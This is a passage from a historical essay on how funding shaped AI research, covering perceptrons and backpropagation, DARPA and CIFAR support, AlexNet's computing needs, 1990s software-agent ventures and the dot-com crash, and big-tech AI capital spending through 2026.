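Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that ONR could offer $40,000 to $50,000 while ARPA was giving hundreds of thousands or even millions. He said Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. Richard O'Brien, a Cornell colleague, remembered Rosenblatt having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield amendment of 1969. Their accounts of the amounts differ, but neither man attributed Rosenblatt's funding problems to the book.

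Minsky and Papert may still have harmed perceptron research before 1969. They had been criticising perceptrons for years, their arguments circulated before publication, and Minsky was a consultant to the SRI group. They also said they were partly trying to stop money and effort from being wasted on the approach.

The book probably did more to keep researchers from coming back. Its mathematics covered only networks with one adjustable layer. For deeper networks it offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile", but most readers took the book as a verdict on the whole approach. In a later article, Olazaran traces this reading to the success of symbolic AI, the rule-based approach that Minsky favoured and whose researchers by then controlled most of the funding.

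Olazaran goes further and argues that the technical evidence did not compel researchers to give up. That seems too strong, since all three groups had tried to train deeper networks and failed.

More money would probably not have solved this problem. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless, and Minsky said the field had no good ideas to spend money on. Both had reasons to defend their past decisions, but Papert made a point that is easier to check. He said the experiments that revived neural networks in 1986 were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s without much funding. If so, researchers lacked a training method rather than money.

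### Backpropagation's delayed uptake

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, had such a method by the early 1970s. His "dynamic feedback" could calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. Similar mathematics already existed in control engineering. Werbos says he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the book's conclusions, and that Minsky was not interested. Minsky remembered the meeting and told Olazaran that the method was slow, needed about 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult.

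Werbos's thesis committee was not convinced either, so his 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting. He says that in 1981 an official at MIT turned down his proposal to use it on neural networks, then moved to a private foundation that helped fund the group that succeeded. Werbos believes his idea spread to that group by word of mouth. David Rumelhart, who led the group, said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing his own version.

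By then, most computer science students were learning AI without neural networks. The most widely used textbook of the late 1970s, by Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, never mentioned them, although Winston specialised in machine learning and vision, according to Communications of the ACM. Elaine Rich dismissed the approach in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, the main rival to Winston's, writing that no attempt had "met with any degree of success". That was unfair to Widrow, whose learning rule was already used in telephone equipment. Three of the eight people who wrote AI textbooks between 1971 and 1977 had earned their doctorates under Minsky.

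Neural network research survived in other departments and other countries. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and a few others continued working on it through the 1970s. Much of this work was closer to brain science than to engineering. Even the Lighthill report had been fairly favorable toward computer models of the brain.

### The revival of the 1980s

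Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, worked with James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton on networks as models of human thought. Their early funding was modest and had little to do with AI. According to the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research that later proved valuable, it included grants from the NSF, the Sloan Foundation, ONR and a private foundation.

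In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the training method now called backpropagation. A perceptron's unit switches abruptly from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output and gives the training rule nothing to work with. Rumelhart's group used units whose output o rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope of that rise is o × (1 − o), which shows how much a small change in a unit's total input will alter its output. Training then takes four steps:

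1. Run an example through the network and compare each output with the correct answer.
2. Give each output unit an error signal, which is the size of its mistake multiplied by its slope.
3. Give each hidden unit an error signal too. To do this, multiply the signal of every unit it feeds by the strength of the connection to that unit, add up the results and multiply by the hidden unit's own slope.
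4. Change each connection in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to and the strength of the input it carried.

Suppose a hidden unit has an output of 0.5, so its slope is 0.25. It feeds two output units with error signals of 0.2 and −0.1, through connections of strength 3 and 1. Its own error signal is 0.25 × (3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1), or 0.125. This is positive, so the unit's output should have been higher, and training adjusts the connections leading into it to raise that output.

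Researchers entered the field before most of the funding arrived. Olazaran reports that a conference on neural networks drew 60 people in 1985, and the next year's drew 160. A larger one in San Diego drew 1,500 in 1987, and its successor drew 2,200 in 1988. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, only 18 per cent came from computer science, while 34 per cent came from electrical engineering and 19 per cent from the physical sciences. The lack of coverage in textbooks may partly explain why so few were computer scientists.

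### DARPA's study of 1987–88

DARPA began a study of neural networks in October 1987, a few months after the San Diego conference, with Widrow as director. The study was ready by February 1988 and led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million. Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had sponsored the study, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb".

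DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months of neural network research. According to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, the agency wanted to find out whether a long-term investment would be wise. The approved funding was about $14 million a year, compared with the $49 million a year in the proposal, but that was still nearly three times what DARPA had spent on expert systems in 1988.

Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, admitted that the programme was a gamble. Small networks had produced modest results, he said, and the hope was that large networks applied to large problems would produce major ones, although no theory supported this. That hope proved correct, but it took more than twenty years to show it.

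The first phase went well enough for DARPA to extend the programme to eight years. Alspector and Dietterich report that neural networks proved clearly superior in tests on speech, sonar signals and military target recognition. But companies kept using the older statistical method for speech, including in the dictation software of the late 1990s.

DARPA also paid for specialized neural network chips, but ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that they overtook these designs, much as general-purpose workstations had overtaken Lisp machines.

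### The second decline

Neural networks improved too slowly in the 1990s to justify the excitement about them. Hinton recalled that his group had expected backpropagation to solve everything and was "a bit puzzled" when it did not. Most networks before about 2010 had only two layers of adjustable weights, because deeper ones were hard to train.

The slope, o × (1 − o), helps explain the difficulty because it is never more than 0.25, and the error signal is multiplied by it at every hidden layer on the way back. After seven such layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal by a factor of 4⁷, or 16,384. Strong connections can make up for some of this, but in practice the first layers often learned very slowly.

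Rival methods then caught up with neural networks. One was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Each problem has only one such boundary, and training always finds it, while a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. People had to design the input features for support vector machines, but the method was easier to use than neural networks and had a clear mathematical theory, part of which came out of neural network research.

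DARPA's neural network programme ended around 1996, and the agency did not start another until 2009. Alspector and Dietterich describe the intervening years as "a bit of a downturn", and the evidence suggests that progress had slowed before the funding ended. The cut still mattered because neural network research then depended on a few patient sponsors.

### Bell Labs and Canada

Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read postcodes. The team, which included Yann LeCun and, for a time, Yoshua Bengio, used a convolutional network. This kind of network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so it can learn a feature in one corner and recognise it in another. In 1996, after successful trials, NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines, according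 to Communications of the ACM.

AT&T, which owned both Bell Labs and NCR, split into three companies that year for reasons unrelated to how well the networks worked. The split left the cheque readers and the researchers who had made them possible at different firms.

Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. Canada's research council for science and engineering supported him, as did the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which governments and private donors fund. In 2004 CIFAR accepted a proposal from Hinton, Bengio and others for a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years, and its members included LeCun and Andrew Ng. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded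 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

The programme cost about $10 million over ten years. DARPA had spent about 14 times as much per year in its first phase, when the field was fashionable. According to Toronto Life, Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever remembered about ten people in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, when jobs and funding were scarce.

In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time, starting without labelled examples. Their paper persuaded more people that deep networks were worth trying, and DARPA started its deep learning programme three years later. Researchers soon dropped the method for most purposes and went back to ordinary backpropagation. CIFAR therefore probably contributed most by keeping good researchers working on the problem until computers were powerful enough.

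Other groups might have made the breakthrough without CIFAR. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, used graphics chips to train convolutional networks and won a 2011 contest for recognising traffic signs. Without CIFAR, the breakthrough would probably have come a year or two later.

### AlexNet

Graphics chips were designed to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many points at once. Neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic. In 2007 Nvidia released tools that made its chips much easier to program for other purposes. The money for this work came mostly from people who played games, and very little came from research budgets.

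The examples came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs published in 2009. Its builders found pictures on the internet and paid people through an online marketplace to check what each one showed. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with a convolutional network now called AlexNet. It had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers, roughly 1,000 times as many weights as Bell Labs' best-known digit reader. The contest counted an error when the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for other systems.

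AlexNet's hidden units output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. The slope of an active unit is therefore 1 instead of at most 0.25, so the error signal shrinks much less as it travels back through the network. The team also switched off half the units in some layers at random during training, which made the network less likely to memorise its examples.

### How much computing did it need?

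AlexNet performs about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions to classify one image, or 1.4 billion operations. Training on an image takes about three times as much work, because the error signals have to travel back and the program has to calculate the change in every weight. The team ran through its 1.2 million images about 90 times:

1.4 billion × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

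Published estimates are close to this, at about 5 × 10¹⁷. The table shows how long that would take on different machines if they ran at the speeds given. The first speed is Moravec's figure for a typical AI program, converted loosely by counting one instruction as one operation.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time for one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher's computer, 1998 | 500 million | 32 years |
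| Fastest supercomputer, 1993 | 60 billion | 97 days |
| Fastest supercomputer, 1997 | 1 trillion | 6 days |
| AlexNet's two graphics cards, 2012 | about 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

The 1997 supercomputer cost roughly $50 million and simulated nuclear weapons. The two graphics cards cost about $1,000 together.

### Could money have brought it forward by a decade?

The argument that it could starts from that table. If the supercomputer lasted five years, each day on it cost about $27,000, so one training run would have cost about $160,000. A hundred runs, enough to try many designs, would have cost $16 million, about 4 per cent of the cost of the programme proposed to DARPA in 1988.

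The labelled images were affordable too. If three people each spent ten seconds checking a picture and earned $10 an hour, checking 1.2 million pictures would take 10,000 hours and cost $100,000. If nine out of ten candidate pictures were unsuitable, the cost would rise to $1 million. Backpropagation and convolutional networks already existed in the 1990s, and the improvements to training were simple enough to program then. On this view, a funder with about $20 million could have had something like AlexNet by 2002.

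The counterargument is that more money would not have shown researchers what to spend it on. Each missing piece looks cheap now because we know it worked. In the late 1990s nobody had shown that a network 1,000 times larger would be much better, and support vector machines did well on small problems with a tiny fraction of the computation. A hundred runs would also have occupied the world's fastest computer for 19 months. They would probably have taken longer than the table suggests, because programs for parallel machines rarely reach full speed, as Moravec had found in 1992.

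Collecting the pictures would also have been harder in 1997. The web was small, Google did not offer image search until 2001, and the online marketplace that ImageNet used opened in 2005. A funder could have had photographs from picture libraries scanned, but would have needed a reason to collect a million of them.

The price of computing gives a more realistic date. Between the 1997 supercomputer and the 2012 graphics cards, the cost of a trillion operations per second fell about 50,000-fold, or by roughly half every year. If the decline was steady, a $1 million machine could have trained AlexNet in a month by about 2000, and a $100,000 machine by about 2003. A well-funded university laboratory could have afforded either.

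Getting from ImageNet in 2009 to AlexNet in 2012 took three years with good tools, and might have taken five to seven without them. A funder who committed to large networks in 2000 might therefore have got the result between 2005 and 2007, five to seven years early. Getting it a decade early would have required someone to commit to large networks on a supercomputer in the late 1990s, when the field was out of favour.

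The programme proposed to DARPA in 1988 would probably not have brought the 2012 breakthrough forward. Its eight years would have ended around 1996, before a supercomputer capable of a trillion operations per second was ready for use, and much of the money would probably have gone to special chips and small networks. A smaller sum ten years later would have been more useful.

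## Software agents and the dot-com crash

Software agents were the fashionable part of AI in the mid-1990s, while neural networks were losing support for the second time. The growing internet seemed to offer agents many places to act. Enthusiasm for the internet also pushed up the share prices of technology companies. The Nasdaq Composite, an index made up largely of these companies, peaked at just over 5,000 points on 10 March 2000 and had lost 78 per cent of its value by October 2002. Agents went out of fashion at around the same time, though the timing alone does not show that the crash was the cause.

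### What people meant by an agent

Researchers used the word "agent" loosely. In distributed AI, it meant one of a group of programs that divided up a problem and negotiated over it. Interface designers used it for a program that a person could give a whole job to, instead of clicking through every step. They had in mind the economists' sense, in which an agent acts for a "principal", as an estate agent does for someone selling a house. Other researchers worked on mobile agents, which could move from one computer to another while running.

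The agents that worked in practice did small jobs, such as sorting email or watching a share price. Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab built an email agent that recorded what its user did with each message. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar earlier ones, predicted that the user would treat this one the same way, and calculated a confidence score. The user set two thresholds. The agent suggested an action if the score was above the lower threshold and acted without asking if it was above the higher one.

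The research community grew quickly. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* lists a new journal and three international conferences that first met in 1995, 1996 and 1997. Some agent researchers already expected exaggerated claims to drive away first interest and then funding, and they advised colleagues to stop calling agents "intelligent".

### General Magic and Telescript

Marc Porat, Bill Atkinson and Andy Hertzfeld left Apple in May 1990 to found General Magic. They planned a handheld communicator and a network on which software agents would run errands for the device's owner. Sony, Motorola, AT&T, Philips and Matsushita had invested by 1992, and each founding partner put in up to $6 million. In February 1995 the company sold $96 million of shares to the public, and the share price soon doubled. It raised about $200 million in all.

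General Magic's programming language for agents was Telescript. In *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994), the company promised agents that would sort correspondence and shop for goods. Each computer on the network ran a Telescript "engine", which hosted "places" such as a shop. When an agent's program reached the instruction "go", the engine paused it, packed up its code and data, and sent it to another engine, where it continued from the next line. There it could request a price from the shop's own agent. A permit limited how long each agent could run and how much it could spend.

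Mobile agents made sense when connections were slow. At 2,400 bits per second, a normal speed for a handheld device of the time, downloading a shop's 500,000-byte catalogue would take 28 minutes. Sending a 5,000-byte agent to search it on the shop's own computer would take 17 seconds.

This worked only if shops ran Telescript engines, and hardly any did. AT&T opened the PersonaLink network in September 1994 to serve Sony's $800 Magic Link and Motorola's Envoy, but it did not connect to the web. By April 1996 it was still the only commercial service using Telescript and had attracted little business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996). In July AT&T (1996) told customers that PersonaLink would close on 30 August, as part of a move from its private networks to the internet. A shopkeeper could set up a website cheaply, without joining an alliance,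 and any customer with a browser could visit it.

Manufacturers had stopped making General Magic's devices by 1997. New managers turned the company towards Portico, a telephone assistant that used speech recognition to handle messages and calendars, and the share price rose from about $1 in 1997 to $18 in 2000. General Magic announced in September 2002 that it was closing. Telescript had failed years before the crash, when the company still had plenty of money, but the crash may well have ended the telephone business.

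### Firefly

Firefly grew out of Ringo, a music recommendation service that Maes and her student Upendra Shardanand opened in 1994. Users rated musicians from 1 to 7, and the program looked for people with similar taste. The version that worked best measured similarity like this:

r = Σ(x − 4)(y − 4) / √[Σ(x − 4)² × Σ(y − 4)²]

Here x and y are two people's ratings of the same musician, 4 is the middle of the scale, and the sums cover every musician both people have rated. The result is 1 for people whose tastes match perfectly and −1 for people with opposite tastes.

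Suppose you give three musicians 7, 6 and 2. Ann gives them 6, 6 and 1, so her similarity to you is 0.94. Carl gives them 5, 7 and 4, and scores 0.69. If Ann gives a fourth musician 7 and Carl gives the same musician 4, the program predicts your rating by averaging theirs, with Ann's counting for more:

(0.94 × 7 + 0.69 × 4) / (0.94 + 0.69) ≈ 5.7

Nobody had to write rules about music, so the service avoided the maintenance that made expert systems expensive. But it needed a lot of users, and it could not recommend a musician whom nobody had rated.

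Maes and several students founded a company in 1995 to develop the idea, and later named it Firefly. It sold other websites software that made recommendations and stored customer profiles. Microsoft bought Firefly in April 1998, reportedly for about $40 million. Microsoft used the profile technology in Passport, its website sign-in system, and closed Firefly's own site the following year.

### Netbot and its shopping agent

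Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington founded Netbot in 1996. Its product, Jango, compared prices across online shops using methods from ShopBot, an earlier research program.

The main difficulty was that every shop laid out its pages differently. ShopBot first searched each shop for a product that could not exist, to learn what the shop's "not found" page looked like. It then searched for popular products, removed whatever appeared on every page, and looked for a repeated pattern of lines containing prices. Once it had learned each shop's pattern, it could answer one request by collecting prices from all of them.

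Excite, which ran a popular web portal, bought Netbot in October 1997 for shares worth about $35 million. Excite merged with the internet provider @Home in 1999. The crash drove the combined company into bankruptcy in 2001, but price comparison continued on other sites.

Shops also had little reason to welcome shopping agents, which might send their customers elsewhere, and investors could not solve this problem. In 1995 Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, which compared the prices of compact discs, and about a third of the shops it searched blocked it. In May 2000 the auction site eBay won a court order against Bidder's Edge, which copied its listings, and Bidder's Edge closed the next year. Later comparison sites avoided the problem by charging shops for the customers they sent.

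| Venture | Money | End of the independent agent business | Time before the March 2000 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Magic's Telescript | about $200 million raised by the company | AT&T closed its network in August 1996 | 3 years 6 months |
| Netbot | sold for about $35 million | Excite bought it in October 1997 | 2 years 5 months |
| Firefly | sold for about $40 million | Microsoft bought it in April 1998 | 1 year 11 months |

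All three dates come well before the crash. The boom may have done more than the bust to end independent work on agents, because it created rich buyers who wanted the technology for other purposes. Many smaller start-ups did close between 2000 and 2002, and some might have built better agents with more time, but the problems were already clear from the best-known ventures.

### Did share prices pay for the research boom?

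American companies spent more on research while share prices were rising. According to *Trends in R&D Performance*, which uses National Science Foundation data, American spending on research and development (R&D) grew by 40.5 per cent between 1994 and 2000, after allowing for inflation. It grew by about 1 per cent the next year and only kept pace with inflation the year after. These figures don't establish that rising share prices caused the extra spending, since good research prospects might have raised both.

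Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, argue that a greater supply of finance explains most of the 1990s boom. They studied listed American companies in seven high-technology industries, including software, from 1990 to 2004. They counted a company as young for the first 15 years after its share price entered their database. Young companies spent an average of 19.4 per cent of their assets on R&D each year and raised the equivalent of 26.8 per cent of their assets by selling shares, whereas mature ones spent 9.8 per cent on R&D and sold very few shares.

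Their model predicts a company's R&D from five things, all measured relative to its assets:

- its R&D the year before
- the square of that figure
- its sales
- its cash flow, meaning the money its own business brings in
- the money it raised from selling shares

The model also allows for lasting differences between companies and for conditions that affected all of them in a given year. If a company can always borrow or raise what it needs, its past R&D should already reflect its plans, and raising more from share sales in a given year should not increase its R&D. This was roughly true of mature companies, but among young ones, cash flow and share sales both had a large effect. Mature companies in the same industries presumably saw many of the same opportunities, so the contrast suggests that the difference was due to access to money.

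Brown and Petersen, two of the same economists, found a similar pattern among manufacturers in *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (2007). R&D spending at companies that had gone public since 1970 boomed and then fell in line with their share sales, while spending at established companies hardly changed. The most successful newcomers had raised, on average, about $20 million from venture capitalists and more than $1 billion from the stock market.

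European evidence supports part of this argument. In *Equity Financing and Innovation*, Martinsson (2009) applied almost the same method to about 700 companies in Britain and nine other countries. Share sales clearly affected R&D at newly listed British companies. Newly listed companies on the Continent also sold shares, worth 70 per cent of their assets at the peak, and their R&D rose from 10.3 per cent of assets in 1998 to 15.9 per cent in 2000. But Martinsson found no link between their share sales and R&D, only between R&D and cash flow. A share boom is therefore not enough by itself to raise research spending.

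These studies have limitations that matter for software agents. Brown and colleagues left out companies whose cash flow was negative over the whole period, because most were outliers. That would exclude many internet start-ups that spent years losing their investors' money. The studies also measure what companies spent on research, which may be a poor guide to what they discovered.

The bust did less harm to research than the fall in share sales suggests. *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* estimates that young companies used their cash reserves to dampen the swings in R&D by about 75 per cent between 1998 and 2002. At that rate, a company that would otherwise have cut $40 million from its research after losing access to the stock market would have cut about $10 million. Companies had good reason to do this because most R&D money pays the salaries of people who are expensive to replace.

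### Riskier bets in hot markets

Unlisted start-ups depend on venture capital. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010. They split the quarters into a more active half and a less active half, based on how many start-ups received their first funding in each quarter.

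| | Funded in active quarters | Funded in quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed | 32 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Sold shares to the public | 10 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the first three years (listed companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The successful start-ups from active quarters were bigger and more inventive than those from quieter quarters, which suggests that investors had not simply become careless. About 10 of every 100 start-ups funded in active quarters went public, at an average value of $376 million. Together they were worth about $3.8 billion when they listed, compared with $2.6 billion for every 100 start-ups funded in quieter quarters. Inflated share prices may explain some of the difference, though the economists still found higher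 values when they compared companies that listed in the same year.

The economists also tested whether money itself changed investors' choices. Pension funds and university endowments tend to give money to venture funds and to buyout funds, which take over established companies, at about the same time. The economists used the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to isolate increases in venture capital unrelated to new technology. The estimated effects on failure and value were larger with this method. It would mislead if buyout money happened to arrive just before risky technologies did, which seems unlikely but is hard to rule out. The same investors also changed their behaviour over the cycle, and the bigger successes came mainly from experienced ones.

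When the economists excluded start-ups funded during the internet bubble, from 1998 to 2000, the estimated effect of an active market on failure fell by more than half. The effect on value at listing hardly changed.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011), in *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, explain the pattern by the risk that a promising company will fail to raise its next round of funding. Suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of raising each round in a hot market and a 60 per cent chance in a cold one. If it needs four more rounds, its chance of raising them all is 66 per cent in the hot market and only 13 per cent in the cold one. Experimental projects often need more rounds to prove themselves, so a cold market hurts them most.

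Google is a good example of a risky investment made when venture funding was plentiful. The venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in the company in early 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated web search, and its stake was worth $4 billion by 2005. A partner at another firm had turned down a chance to meet the founders.

### Agent research on public money

Government support for agent research continued through the dot-com crash. The European Commission began funding AgentLink, a network of universities and companies working on agents, in 1998, and renewed it in 2000 and 2004. AgentLink paid mainly for meetings, training and plans for future research, so it did more to keep the research community together than to produce new systems.

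In the United States, DARPA funded the Control of Agent-Based Systems programme to make agents from different laboratories work together. In August 2000, five months after the market peaked, DARPA started the DARPA Agent Markup Language programme. A person reading "45" on a web page can see that it is a price, but a program may take it for a weight or a page number. The new language let the page's owner label what such data meant, and it helped produce a 2004 web standard for describing data.

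James Hendler, a University of Maryland computer scientist who managed agent research at DARPA, had hoped that the Semantic Web would provide the infrastructure that web agents lacked. In *Agents and the Semantic Web*, Hendler (2001) agreed with a sceptical speaker that this infrastructure was not yet in place, but thought the speaker far too pessimistic about how long it would take. In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) complained that there had been much research and talk about agents but few real uses.

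Peter McBurney and Michael Luck, who had both helped to run AgentLink, disagreed, replying in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* (2007) that agent technologies were everywhere. Whether they were right depends largely on what counts as an agent. By 2007 people used recommendations and price comparison daily, though few still called them agents. Hardly anyone had the kind of agent promised in the 1990s, a program that could take a general instruction and carry it out across several websites.

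Publicly funded research is a rough guide to what would have happened without the crash. Researchers in Europe and the United States kept their public funding through the worst of it but still had not built a generally useful agent by 2007. Programs could not understand ordinary requests well enough, and the language models that eventually could needed far more computing power than anybody could afford in 2000. The crash therefore probably delayed useful agents by no more than a year or two.

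### CALO and Siri

DARPA's largest effort on assistants began in 2003, when technology shares were still far below their peak. Its Personalized Assistant that Learns programme paid SRI to lead CALO, a project with more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities. CALO gathered the documents a user needed for a meeting, transcribed the discussion, tracked who had promised to do what, and could draft a presentation. Each year DARPA let the system learn for a week and measured how much it had improved. The project had to pass this test to continue. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, admit that these tests were often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, but think they also led to new insights.

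Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, used the system every day and built on it to develop a simpler way of making assistants. A developer drew a network of related ideas. For booking a table, the network might link "restaurant" to a type of food, a place, a time and a number of people. The program filled in what it could from the words in a request, asked the user for the rest, and sent the details to a booking website. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI paid to turn this into a phone assistant and set up a separate company, Siri. Apple bought Siri in 2010, a few weeks after its app came out, and built it into the iPhone the next year.

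Cheyer says in the same article that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA. He and the people who wrote the article all worked on DARPA programmes, so they have reason to credit the agency generously. Siri left out most of CALO's machine learning, and it depended on things DARPA had not funded through CALO, such as smartphones, fast mobile networks and websites that programs could use. Google was also working on voice search by 2008. DARPA's money probably brought a popular phone assistant forward by one to three years.

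The speech recognition technology behind Siri had also been through a bankruptcy. In 2000 James and Janet Baker sold their dictation company, Dragon Systems, to the Belgian firm Lernout & Hauspie for shares. Within months an accounting scandal bankrupted Lernout & Hauspie and made the shares worthless. Another company, later renamed Nuance, bought the technology in 2001 and went on to supply Apple with speech recognition for Siri.

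### What the crash left behind

Telephone and cable companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Global Crossing listed assets of more than $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and at the end of 2003 a Singaporean company bought a majority of it for $250 million. The cables' new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had not paid the full cost of laying them. Cheap capacity removed the original reason for mobile agents. The 500,000-byte catalogue that took 28 minutes to download in 1994 took four seconds at a million bits per second, so a program could stay on one computer and fetch the data it needed.

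Several web companies survived the crash with their customers and technology intact. Amazon sold about $670 million of bonds in Europe in February 2000, a month before the market peaked, and the money helped it survive a fall of more than 90 per cent in its share price. In 2005 it opened the online labor marketplace that ImageNet's builders used. Google's advertising profits later paid for a great deal of AI research.

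Skilled people also moved to other work. Etzioni founded Farecast, which predicted whether air fares would rise or fall, and Microsoft bought it in 2008. Two former General Magic employees helped create the phones that eventually brought assistants to the public. Tony Fadell led development of Apple's iPod and worked on the first iPhones, and Andy Rubin co-founded Android.

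## The investment boom in deep learning since 2012

AlexNet came out of a grant-funded university laboratory, but Google employed its three creators within months. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company with no products and auctioned it to large technology firms in December 2012. Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to *Genius Makers* (2021) by the journalist Cade Metz. The bid was more than four times what CIFAR's neural network programme cost in ten years.

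### From grants to company profits

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt. Alphabet could cover losses of that size with its advertising profits, much as telephone charges had once paid for Bell Laboratories.

Donations could not pay for the computing OpenAI wanted. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges when they started it as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, but it received only about $130 million. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, explaining that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

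Training runs were becoming much more expensive. The figures below are rough estimates, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI and the Stanford AI Index, and they cover only each model's final training run. The AlexNet cost assumes its $1,000 pair of graphics cards would have lasted three years.

| Model | Year | Training compute (operations) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | about $5 |
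| Google's first transformer | 2017 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | about $900 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $4.3 million |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $78 million |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million |

Compute rose about a billionfold in 13 years while cost rose about a hundred-millionfold, so cheaper calculation accounts for only about a tenfold increase. It would account for more if AlexNet had run on data-centre chips, which cost far more than the gaming cards it used. Even so, most of the increase clearly came from AI companies spending more.

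The figure for 2026 is much less well supported. *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, from the Chinese business column 巨潮WAVE (2026), puts the cost of training Anthropic's Mythos model at about $10 billion without explaining the estimate.

Final training runs are a small part of what laboratories spend on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research, mostly on experiments and on models it never released.

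### From profits to outside money

The largest sums go into data centres. These are the combined capital budgets of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, rounded from company reports and news coverage:

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $11 billion |
| 2019 | $70 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $250 billion |
| 2025 | $400 billion |
| 2026 (plans) | up to $740 billion |

The totals include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and almost none of the 2012 total was for AI. Most of the rise since 2023 is for AI. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend up to another $88 billion.

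Even these companies could not pay for all of this from their own income. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet generated about $42 billion in cash, but its capital spending was $51.4 billion, more than twice what it had been a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the cash it generated minus its capital spending, was therefore minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

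Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares, including $10 billion worth to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Its long-term debt was nearly six times its level a year earlier.

Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion over the same year, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The company still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but it was creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening its founder's control. *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to a filing, Meta may need hundreds of billions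 of dollars over several years.

Much of the future spending is already under contract. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count summarised in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases that had not yet begun made up $1.3 trillion of this, and most of the rest was orders for equipment, energy and buildings. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier.

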